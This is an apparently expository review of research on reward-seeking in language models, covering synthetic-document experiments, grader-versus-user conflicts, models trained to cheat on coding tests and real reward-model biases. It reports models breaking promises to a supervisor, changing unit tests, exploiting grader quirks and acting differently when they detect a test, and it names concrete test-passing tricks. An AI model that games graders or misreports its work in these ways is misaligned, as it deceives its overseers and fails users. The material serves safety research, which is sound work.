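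A useful test for the Llama model would be to add documents reporting that developers had removed the preference for chocolate from reward models, with no such report about the other biases. The test should use a held-out bias, since a model might continue a behaviour just because it was rewarded for it in training. The new documents would make chocolate even more salient, so if the model stopped adding it, salience could not explain why it had added chocolate before.

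To rule out imitation as well, the documents should state that AI assistants still have the old habit. Documents in which reward models favour a feature that no assistant has adopted would also be informative, because a reward-seeking model should adopt that feature, unlike one that imitates other assistants.

A test in which the user forbids the feature is more one-sided. If someone asks for a soup without chocolate because of an allergy and the model adds it anyway, the model is probably not trying to serve the user. Leaving the chocolate out is only weak evidence that it is, because a reward-seeking model might do the same if it expected a reward model to penalise an answer that ignores a direct request.

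### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for a common cause in the model's internal activity, for example with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks the activity down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Sheshadri and colleagues used one made for the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the documents about biases. They ranked its features by their activity at the start of the assistant's turn across the DPO prompts, and examined the top 20.

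One feature, 30277, fires where the model exploits a bias. It responds to populations in parentheses, needless decimal places, film recommendations, reminders to vote and compare-and-contrast lists. It also fires on the synthetic documents where they mention the Oxford study or describe the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model has learned a common mechanism for these behaviours and has connected it with the documents' information about reward models.

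However, the feature is not specific to biases. In the original Llama model, it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. It may partly reflect a technical style, which would explain why it fires on "31.0 days" but not why it fires on a reminder to vote. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report suppressing the feature, so it may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

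The Anthropic researchers who asked about law schools did run causal tests, on the original Haiku model. They found several features related to the biases in the documents. In pretraining text, one of these features fires almost only on passages about the Oxford study or its supposed findings, but it fired in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same 100 questions and statements without the conversation format, it fired for only one, a request for a poem. They then suppressed the bias-related features and measured what changed.

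| Behaviour | Training | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | Held out | About 48% | About 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911 after listing law schools | Held out | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote after listing law schools | Rewarded | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best soup ingredient in one word | Rewarded | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

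Suppressing features tied to the documents removed much of a held-out behaviour, which is the strongest evidence for a common cause. If the model had learned only separate habits, suppression should have removed less.

The soup question shows that a habit can exist alongside the common cause. When the researchers traced what led to the answer "Chocolate", they found that the features for biases contributed only weakly. Features active for recipes in general, such as those for herbs, contributed more. Ordinary cooking text would not connect these features to chocolate, so the researchers attribute the connection to the reward for chocolate. In the formula, the model had both a large h for chocolate and a shared c, and suppressing c was still enough to change the answer.

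It is less clear what the common cause represents. The features were active throughout conversations and mostly inactive elsewhere, so the model had tied the biases to the role of an assistant. Salience alone would probably have made them active in other text too, at least in text about food or poetry. Imitation fits this pattern well, because the documents apparently describe an assistant's habits. Reward-seeking fits too, because reward models score an assistant's answers.

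Separating these two explanations would require suppressing the model's representations of reward while leaving its knowledge of the biases intact. The features in these tests are too coarse for that, since they respond to both the Oxford study and the biases it lists, both of which the documents present as facts about reward models.

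## Setting the grader's preference against the user's

To tell whether a model serves its grader or its user, researchers need cases where the grader's preference conflicts with the user's. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used synthetic documents to create such conflicts. They tested models they had trained to please a grader and others that nobody had deliberately trained to do so.

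### Why documents about one party were not enough

The researchers began with a simpler design. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which a party, such as the grader, prefers a certain coding style, and another copy on documents in which the same party prefers the opposite style. The two copies should write code differently if the model tries to satisfy that party, and much the same way if it doesn't.

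The researchers tested this design on models they had trained to please one known party, so they knew what the result should be. The design failed because the models changed their coding style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

The models' written reasoning showed why. In one case, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an invented EU regulation that requires list comprehensions. (A list comprehension builds a whole list in a single Python expression, whereas a for-loop can add the items one at a time.) When asked for a short function, the model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and it used a list comprehension.

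This is belief transfer, which may partly be a side effect of SDF if learning a new preference also changes what the model believes about other parties. But the inference can also be sensible. A company that sells software in Europe has reason to follow EU law, and a model that wants to serve users could reasonably assume that graders reward what users like. A more precise way of implanting beliefs would not prevent such inferences.

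Users obviously don't want chocolate in hummus, but they might well want a list comprehension, so the researchers had to specify what the user wanted.

### Opposite claims for two copies

In the improved design, the documents describe two parties with opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. Another copy learns the reverse. The researchers give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses double quotes. If f is the feature and R is the share of answers that have it, then

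gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, rival prefers f)

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, calls this the grader gap. It is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the rival's.

A model that aims to serve users no longer has a reason to assume they share the grader's taste, because the documents contradict this. The effects of salience should also largely cancel out, since both copies' documents discuss both kinds of quotation mark and both the grader and users.

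Belief transfer can still affect parties that the documents leave out. Suppose a model is trying to please OpenAI's leadership and learns that OpenAI's own grader prefers double quotes while users prefer single ones. It might assume that the leadership agrees with the grader, which would produce a positive gap even though the model isn't trying to please the grader itself. This makes it important that the researchers also set the grader against the leadership. They acknowledge that something they did not test, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence a model more than the grader does.

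A plain difference in rates can hide a strong effect when a feature is already very common or very rare. If a model uses double quotes 95% of the time, learning that the grader likes them can add at most five points. The researchers therefore mainly report the gap in log-odds:

log-odds gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two rates in the first formula. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 on this scale, and a rise from 89% to 99% as 2.50. The logarithm would be infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, so the researchers add one answer with the feature and one without it to each count. A feature that appears in none of 300 answers gets a rate of 1/302.

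### A promise to a supervisor

The most striking results come from a test of honesty that used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. These checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so they may behave differently from the released o3.

In the test, the model has to complete a coding task with a restricted file-editing tool. To get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

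One copy of each checkpoint was trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands completing tasks at all costs. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Log-odds gap |
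|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Swapping the two parties' preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. For the late checkpoint, the log-odds gap is log(0.87/0.13) − log(0.09/0.91), or about 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21.

In one hand-picked example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which an honest refusal would fail, so it made the promise and broke it.

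Both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than the original, probably because both sets of documents drew attention to honesty. This should not by itself create a gap between the copies, but it makes the individual rates hard to interpret. For example, 9% is not a good estimate of how often the late checkpoint would break promises if OpenAI simply started to reward honesty.

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before training on the documents, so most of its gap came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. Long training on tasks with tests may have already taught the late checkpoint that graders reward completion, so only the opposite claim was new. Alternatively, the documents about completion may have encouraged it to break promises, but the added attention to honesty cancelled this out.

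In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. The promise test resembles situations described in the documents, which probably made the grader's supposed preference easier to recall than in an unfamiliar setting.

### Neutral coding styles and four parties

A model may have its own reasons to prefer honesty or finished work, so Højmark and colleagues based their main measurements on choices of coding style that have no right answer:

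- list comprehensions or for-loops
- double or single quotation marks
- code that catches errors and returns a fallback value, or code that stops as soon as something goes wrong

They wrote documents about the preferences of four parties.

| Party | Its preference in the documents |
|---|---|
| Grader | OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to one style |
| Users | Developers around the world who use AI coding assistants favour one style |
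| OpenAI's leadership | Executives have made one style company policy |
| EU law | The invented Digital Code Clarity Act requires one style |

EU law serves as a control, since a model writing code would probably not think about it much.

With four parties, three features and two possible preferences for each, the researchers needed 24 universe contexts. They generated 4,600 documents (about 10.2 million tokens) from each context. They trained each copy of a model on two opposing sets, or 9,200 documents in total. The sets match in length to within 500 tokens, so both parties in a conflict get about the same amount of text.

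The content is harder to match. In a sample document about the grader, a reviewer gives pass rates of 96% for code with list comprehensions and about 81% for code in general. A sample about the leadership is the transcript of an invented company meeting, where a sales executive reports that customers had noticed consistent quotation marks in code generated by OpenAI's products.

The researchers had tried to keep AI behaviour out of the documents, but this transcript describes it. A model that imitated that behaviour would side with the leadership, so this flaw would make the grader gap smaller, though other differences between the sets could make it larger.

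The researchers left out the document tag and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used to reduce salience, because models in their own early experiments had often failed to use the claims on tasks. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes a more drastic remedy, putting prompts from the test at the start of the training documents. This improved recall more than any other method they tried, but it made some models write like web pages and lose much of their ability as assistants, so the researchers largely abandoned it.

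Training on the documents also had side effects without this remedy. Between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's answers contained gibberish, often because the model didn't stop when it had finished. The researchers excluded these answers from the results. Some of the models trained on documents also scored lower on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. To draw conclusions about the original model, the researchers have to assume that the documents changed its beliefs without changing its other tendencies in ways that affect the gap. They did not check this on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

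### Models known to serve one party

To test whether the gap identifies the right party, Højmark and colleagues used the three copies of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. To make each copy, they put the model in situations where the three parties' preferences conflicted and instructed it to serve one of them. They kept the cases where it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning to present serving that party as its own aim. They then trained the copy on the rewritten cases.

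The training mostly worked. Asked who it was optimising for, the grader-pleasing copy named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership-pleasing copy named the leadership 94% of the time, and the user-pleasing copy named users 82% of the time. In new conflicts, each copy chose the option its party preferred about 70% of the time.

The researchers then trained these models on the opposing documents. On short Python tasks, every gap showed the model favouring the party it was meant to please. For example, the grader-pleasing model used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed.

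Three further tests used longer programming exercises, coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, and the promise test, this time scored for coding style. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models again mostly sided with the party they were trained to please. But the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in all three tests.

The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so training it to please users had to overcome that tendency. Earlier versions of the user-pleasing model also often fell back on OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions, which places company policy above users' requests. The bias towards the grader shrank as the researchers added more varied training data. In all four tests, the user-pleasing model sided with users more than the original model did.

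This explanation is reasonable, but the result limits what we can conclude from a single gap. The method gave a grader-leaning score to a model that its makers had trained to please users and that usually named users as its priority. However, it did detect which direction training had changed the model. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is therefore stronger evidence than the sign of the gap in one version.

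### The trend during o3's training

The researchers next compared four o3 checkpoints, from early to late in the reinforcement learning run. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten involved a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

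On average, the late checkpoint favored the grader's preference more than the early one did, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. If reinforcement learning had only made o3 more responsive to any preference it read about, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should have grown similarly.

The table gives the estimated probability that the gap in favour of the first party was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. A value of 0.5 means the gap was as likely to have shrunk as to have grown.

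| Conflict | Average of 14 tests | Short Python tasks | Ethical dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 | 0.430 | 0.485 |
| Leadership and EU law | 0.835 | 0.092 | 0.527 |

The average trend is clear but does not hold on every task. On the ethical-dilemma tasks, o3 probably became less inclined to side with the grader against users. The evidence was mixed on the longer programming exercises. On the ten added tasks, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader had a probability above 0.95. The researchers don't know why the trend is weaker on some tasks.

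These probabilities account for the limited number of answers, but not for chance differences between training runs. The researchers usually trained only one copy for each condition. When they repeated one condition five times with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and different samples of the documents, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. This suggests differences between runs are small compared with the larger gaps, although any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents. A more basic limitation is that all the checkpoints came from one reinforcement learning run, and another run might produce a different trend.

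### Whether later checkpoints only used the documents more

A model has to recall the documents for them to affect its code, and o3 recalled them more often later in training. On the ten added tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint.

If the model recalls the documents more often, the gap could increase even though the model favors the grader no more strongly when it recalls them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always sides with the grader when it recalls the documents and otherwise ignores both parties. If it goes from recalling them in 10% of its answers to 50%, the gap grows from 10 points to 50.

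To check for this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The average gap in favour of the grader still grew against each rival, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on each of the ten added tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and sometimes none. The comparison therefore used only seven or eight of the 14 tests, depending on the rival.

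The check also accepts answers that recall only the grader's preference. The researchers counted mentions by party only in the four original tests, where the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned what the other parties wanted. A model that recalls only the grader's preference for double quotes may miss the conflict, and it could again treat double quotes as the users' preference too. A stricter check would keep only answers that recall both preferences, though few might remain.

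Remembering one party's preference better than the other's could itself be a sign of whom the model serves. The researchers saw this in the leadership-pleasing copy of gpt-oss-120b, after it had learned that EU law prefers list comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. Asked what EU law prefers, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. In a repeat of the test, 18% of its answers recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's. When the researchers trained the model on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time, so the documents were not too hard to learn.

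By analogy, o3 may recall the grader's preferences because it cares about the grader. Or it may just associate code more with graders than with users or executives. The researchers propose setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code as graders are, but they have not run this test.

Other explanations for the trend look weaker. The later checkpoints do not seem to have learned much more from the documents, since all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, and their recall of the rival's preference was high and did not steadily improve. The later checkpoints did, however, mix up the parties less often during tasks. They also tended to reason for longer, but the late checkpoint sided with the grader more even among answers of similar length. The trend was the same with plain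 rates as with log-odds.

Differences between the sets of documents make the size of a gap at any one checkpoint hard to interpret. They matter less for the trend, because the researchers used the same documents throughout. They could still produce a trend if o3 gradually came to doubt the documents about users and leadership but not those about the grader. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's average ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with similar drops for all four parties. This is only weak evidence against such a shift, because judging a document on sight is different from believing it after training.

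A model might also realise that the documents are fake and behave as it thinks the researchers want. The researchers used other language models to help search about 80,000 answers for signs of this. They found only one such answer, in which a model trained to cheat on coding tests considered whether the information about graders was a red herring. The search could only find doubts that a model had written down.

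The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which may be harder to fool. Synthetic documents can contain obvious patterns. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that the name "Sarah Chen" at one point appeared 439,000 times in the researchers' data. A Sarah Chen also moderates the invented meeting at OpenAI.

### The same conflict in a prompt

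The researchers also tried describing the two parties' preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources than training on documents. The model o3 showed signs of reward-seeking here too. Højmark and colleagues describe a related test in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The late checkpoint answered 4, which the grader would reward.

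However, o3 did not consistently side with the grader more as training progressed. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, but the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences appeared in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint sided with the grader more than the late one.

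Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't reliably measure its strength. The late checkpoint reasoned more about whether it was being tested and was worse at following instructions in general, and either difference could distort the result. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was especially sensitive to the wording. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favoured the grader over its two rivals by 19 and 40 points. When the researchers added a short label that hinted at a hidden task, it favoured the rivals over the grader by 9 and 5 points.

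These are good reasons to distrust the prompts, but the researchers also rely on the prompt results differing from the document results and conflicting with their expectation that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning. Someone who doubted that expectation could treat the difference as evidence against the documents instead, so it is important to test the document method on models whose training should have changed their attitude to graders.

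### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both models learned to change the tests instead of solving the problems.

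Højmark and colleagues trained the cheating models and their original versions on the same documents about coding style. The table shows the gap in favour of the grader, averaged over the three rivals, for list comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Original version | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the two models matches the earlier impression of Redwood's researchers that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly and reasoned more openly about reward. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well, since they describe OpenAI's grader and leadership. On the promise test, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, partly because it almost never wrote code that catches errors, regardless of the documents' claims.

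The experiment resembles the test on held-out biases with the stages reversed. The models were first rewarded for cheating and then read documents saying that graders like a certain coding style, so the documents could not have taught them to associate cheating with list comprehensions while they were being rewarded. Examples that slipped through a filter can't explain the result either, because Redwood's reward depended on passing tests and the researchers set the direction of the grader's preference afterwards.

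Imitation is also a less likely explanation here than in the bias experiments, because the original versions of the models were given the same documents and sided with the grader less. Learning to cheat may still have mainly made the models think about graders more often, which would help them recall the documents. That would change how they treat graders, but not necessarily whose wishes they put first.

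The results also weaken the objection that the researchers simply planted the reward-seeking in these experiments. The replication Anthropic published is open to that objection, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their model to exploit biases. Redwood set out to produce models that cheat, but that training did not involve the coding styles. The o3 run was not designed to produce reward-seeking, so the growing gap appears to be a side effect of training for capability.

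The researchers did not test o3 after safety training, so it is unclear how much of this tendency remained in the model that OpenAI released. But gpt-oss-120b is a released model, and it favoured the grader by an average of 33 points before Redwood trained it to cheat.

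## From fictional biases to real weaknesses of raters

The experiments on invented biases are interesting mainly for what they might mean for ordinary training. Researchers publish papers about the flaws of real reward models, and these papers end up on the public web, where developers collect training data. A model that reads them and then earns reward for exploiting some of the flaws might begin to exploit the rest. This argument needs four premises:

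1. Real reward models have stable biases.
2. Language models learn about these biases from public text.
3. Training rewards models for exploiting some of the biases, and models use what they know about graders.
4. Exploitation spreads from the rewarded biases to others that a model has only read about.

### Biases of real reward models

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that then led the benchmark RewardBench 2. They had other language models rewrite answers so that two versions differed in one feature, then compared the scores. The strength of the bias towards a feature A is

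R(A) = average of [r(answer with A) − r(answer without A)]

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged each pair, as a substitute for human judges. J(A) is the share of pairs in which it preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

To find candidates, the researchers showed a language model sample answers with their scores and asked which features seemed to go with high scores. They tested its suggestions, kept the most promising, and had a model propose variations on those. One line of suggestions began with a typo in a sample answer. Spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spaces between words raised it. This led to triple spaces, which raised the score by 0.41 on average, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead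 of 0.41 predicts that raters would choose the triple-spaced answer 60% of the time.

Made-up details had a much larger effect. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, adding false but believable details raised the score by 2.52, equivalent to a predicted preference of 93%, but the judge preferred those answers in 16% of pairs.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, ten of which held up on new questions. Many of the biases depend on the topic. For example, the reward model strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of questions. It preferred triple spaces in most, but not all, topics that call for conversational answers.

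Claude's judgments may differ from people's, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using human raters. It isolated several suspect features and found that a preference model disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. A possible explanation is that, in the training data, the features were unevenly distributed between the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected, so a reward model could learn to rely on them.

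Some of a reward model's biases come from its base language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the values of reward models differ systematically between base models, such as Llama and Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one with the taste for triple spaces.

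| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct solutions to school maths problems, expanded from about 170 words to about 480 | The oldest model favoured long solutions, while several newer ones penalised them |
| Confidence | Answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure" at the start | All five preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer |
| Sycophancy | Questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer | The models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time |
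| Answer order | The correct option in different positions | All five favoured some positions |
| Style | Text more or less typical of ten language models | All five showed weak correlations with particular models' styles |

In the sycophancy test, the researchers used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing, so the errors were due to the suggestion and not to a lack of knowledge. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the reward models' accuracy, by an average of 22.6%.

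The length result shows that a published bias may not be permanent. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the old preference for long answers, but they apparently overcorrected, so the models sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Three of the five models had the same training on different base models, yet they sided with a mistaken user 24%, 31% and 43% of the time.

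Real reward models have measurable biases that recur on new questions. Every model that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to confident wording and to agreement with the user, so a language model could reasonably predict that its own reward model has these biases. It would be much harder to predict how length affects that reward model's scores.

### What models know about their raters

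Developers' web crawlers can almost certainly reach the relevant papers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web pages among the model's training data and gives June 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, a few months after the studies of Skywork-V2-8B appeared. But a model may have been trained on a paper without being able to recall its findings, and the experiments on synthetic documents showed that models often fail to act on claims they can recall.

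A limited search of the literature found no direct test of whether language models can state or predict what reward models or human raters prefer, so this premise should count as untested. Wang and colleagues allowed for such knowledge when they had a language model propose features. They didn't tell it that they were looking for reward-model biases, in case it fell back on ones it had read about, but they didn't test whether telling it would have had this effect.

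The nearest evidence concerns models' knowledge of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did. Models predicted their behaviour just as well when asked about capable AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's measure). The models apparently had a general theory of how AI behaves but little specific knowledge of themselves.

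Models' knowledge of graders may be similarly general. A model could know that reward models tend to score confident answers higher without knowing anything about the reward model in its own training. It could then exploit widespread biases, but it would not know whether to write long or short answers, and it would be unlikely to know about a quirk involving triple spaces.

A model can also predict its reward model without reading about it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* turned the differences between two base models' probabilities into a kind of reward score, which showed the same value biases as the finished reward models. A chatbot and a reward model built from the same base may therefore share some preferences. The chatbot could guess the reward model's preferences from its own, and it would partly satisfy them without trying to.

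A good test would separate these possibilities. Researchers could take pairs of answers that differ in one feature and choose those where the reward model's ranking differs from people's. They could then ask two versions of a language model which answer the reward model scores higher, one version with training data that ends before the bias became public and one with later data. If only the later version predicted the triple-space bias, it would very likely have learned about it from text. A more demanding test would check whether the language model can predict the biases of one reward model better than those of reward models in general.

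### Reward for exploits that models have read about

Ordinary training must reward some exploitation of graders' weaknesses, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards for invented details may help explain an earlier finding that RLHF can make models' answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. It is uncertain whether models also use what they have read about graders, in addition to what they learn by trial and error.

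MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that one version of the experiment taught a model about real exploits through synthetic documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

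Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. They generated about 70,000 documents, such as blog posts and research papers, about three ways to make a faulty program pass its tests:

- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeds
- ending the program with a success code before the tests run
- adding a file that changes the test report to "passed"

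Unlike those in the Oxford study, these documents described flaws that existed in the training environment. The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on them, then briefly trained the models to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for formatting the reasoning correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the problems, so honest attempts by these smaller models probably earned little beyond the format reward.

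The documents taught the models about the exploits, but before reinforcement learning they mostly did not make the models cheat more unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. With reinforcement learning, both Olmo models reliably learned to cheat, in two runs each, but neither gpt-oss model did. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with a prompt that described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to cheat.

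The gpt-oss models failed even though they knew about the exploits too. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit that a model tries, and Golechha and colleagues had to adjust their training to encourage exploration even for the models that succeeded. A description in the prompt may have led gpt-oss to make the first few attempts. Another difference is that the researchers trained Olmo on the documents before it had learned to act as an assistant, whereas OpenAI had already finished training gpt-oss.

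This experiment is more realistic than the one with chocolate, but it concerned flaws in automatic tests. A program either passes a test or doesn't, and a described trick earns the full reward the first time it works. Confident wording may raise a reward model's score only slightly, and that gain is harder to notice among everything else that affects the score. The experiment also doesn't show how much the documents contributed. The main comparison models trained in an environment with the exploits disabled, so we can't tell from them how often Olmo would have discovered the tricks without reading about them.

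### Thinking about graders during training

Developers have also found signs that models reason about how a grader will judge them, even without training on planted documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 quotes reasoning from early in the model's training. In one case, the model was adding a post to a business's scheduling tool. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the model reasoned about what "the grader" would check and listed a discount code, a link and the absence of hashtags. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model reasoned that the grader's clock might be wrong instead of asking about the date.

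In both cases, the model was trying to predict how a grader would check the user's stated requirements. It was not relying on a known grader error, such as a preference for confident wording. But the habit of predicting what a grader will notice would make knowledge of such errors useful.

Anthropic found no clear cases of this open speculation in the finished model. It also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, to look for thoughts about graders that the model did not write down. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. Signs of gaming the grader appeared in 0.5% of all sampled episodes. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic does not regard either figure as precise.

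Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, tests whether awareness of graders also affects behaviour. The researchers studied a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways. This awareness grew during training and was most common in coding tasks where another model scored the answers and seemed easiest to exploit.

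The researchers then weakened the model's internal representation of being graded. To find it, they compared the model's activity after a prompt saying that an assistant was writing code with its activity after one that added that the code would receive a grade. Subtracting the difference during the task reduced three habits:

- describing minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
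- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The reward for the model's behaviour also fell, most of all when the subtracted representation was specifically about exploiting a model that judges style. The model's actual solutions changed little.

This is the most direct evidence that thoughts about a grader can help a real model earn reward. It is consistent with a model exploiting a weakness of its rater, since talking about following instructions is easier than following them and may score just as well. But Anthropic does not trace how the model came to associate these habits with graders. Reward during training would be enough to teach that association, without any papers about reward models.

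The effect may also be partly limited to training. Anthropic found little awareness of graders when its own staff used the model. But when the researchers made the training prompts look more like ordinary use, the three habits declined much more clearly than awareness of graders did. So other features of the training prompts must also encourage the habits.

Later models have shown a related sensitivity to being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that made cheating tempting. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task.

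cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic judged awareness of a test to have shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, that figure doesn't reveal how the choices would otherwise have differed. These findings concern evaluations, and a model may treat a grader in training differently. But together with o3's growing tendency to side with the grader during reinforcement learning, they make it plausible that models use their beliefs about who is judging them.

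### From rewarded weaknesses to the others

No experiment so far has tested whether exploitation spreads from one real weakness of a grader to another that the model has only read about. The evidence comes from partly or wholly artificial cases. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, exploitation spread to five invented biases, but most of the high-scoring answers came from a model instructed to seek reward. Redwood's models learned a real exploit, changing the tests, and then more closely followed the grader's preferences in coding style, which were invented.

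The experiment by Golechha and colleagues could not show this kind of spread, because all three exploits in the documents earned reward. The researchers could test for it by disabling one exploit during training, then restoring it and checking whether the model tries it sooner than a model that had read the same documents but learned to solve problems honestly.

Their models generalised unevenly from cheating to other misconduct. One Olmo 7B model gave misaligned responses 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague, but no more than 5.5% of the time in the three other tests they list for it. Even consistent misconduct of this kind would not show that a model was using particular facts about its graders, because it could have become less trustworthy in general without using them.

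Experiments on other rules and values also found weaker and less reliable generalisation to behaviours that training had not demonstrated. Real weaknesses of raters differ from invented biases in several other ways, most of which make this generalisation less likely.

Synthetic documents about a false claim are numerous and agree with each other. Papers about real biases are a tiny part of a model's pretraining data and often disagree, since they test different reward models with different methods. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried diluting their synthetic documents with ordinary text, but Golechha and colleagues used undiluted documents in their main runs. However, the largest models may need fewer mentions of a bias to learn it than the models in these experiments did. Real findings also fit with other text a model has read about human judgment, such as advice on how to sound persuasive.

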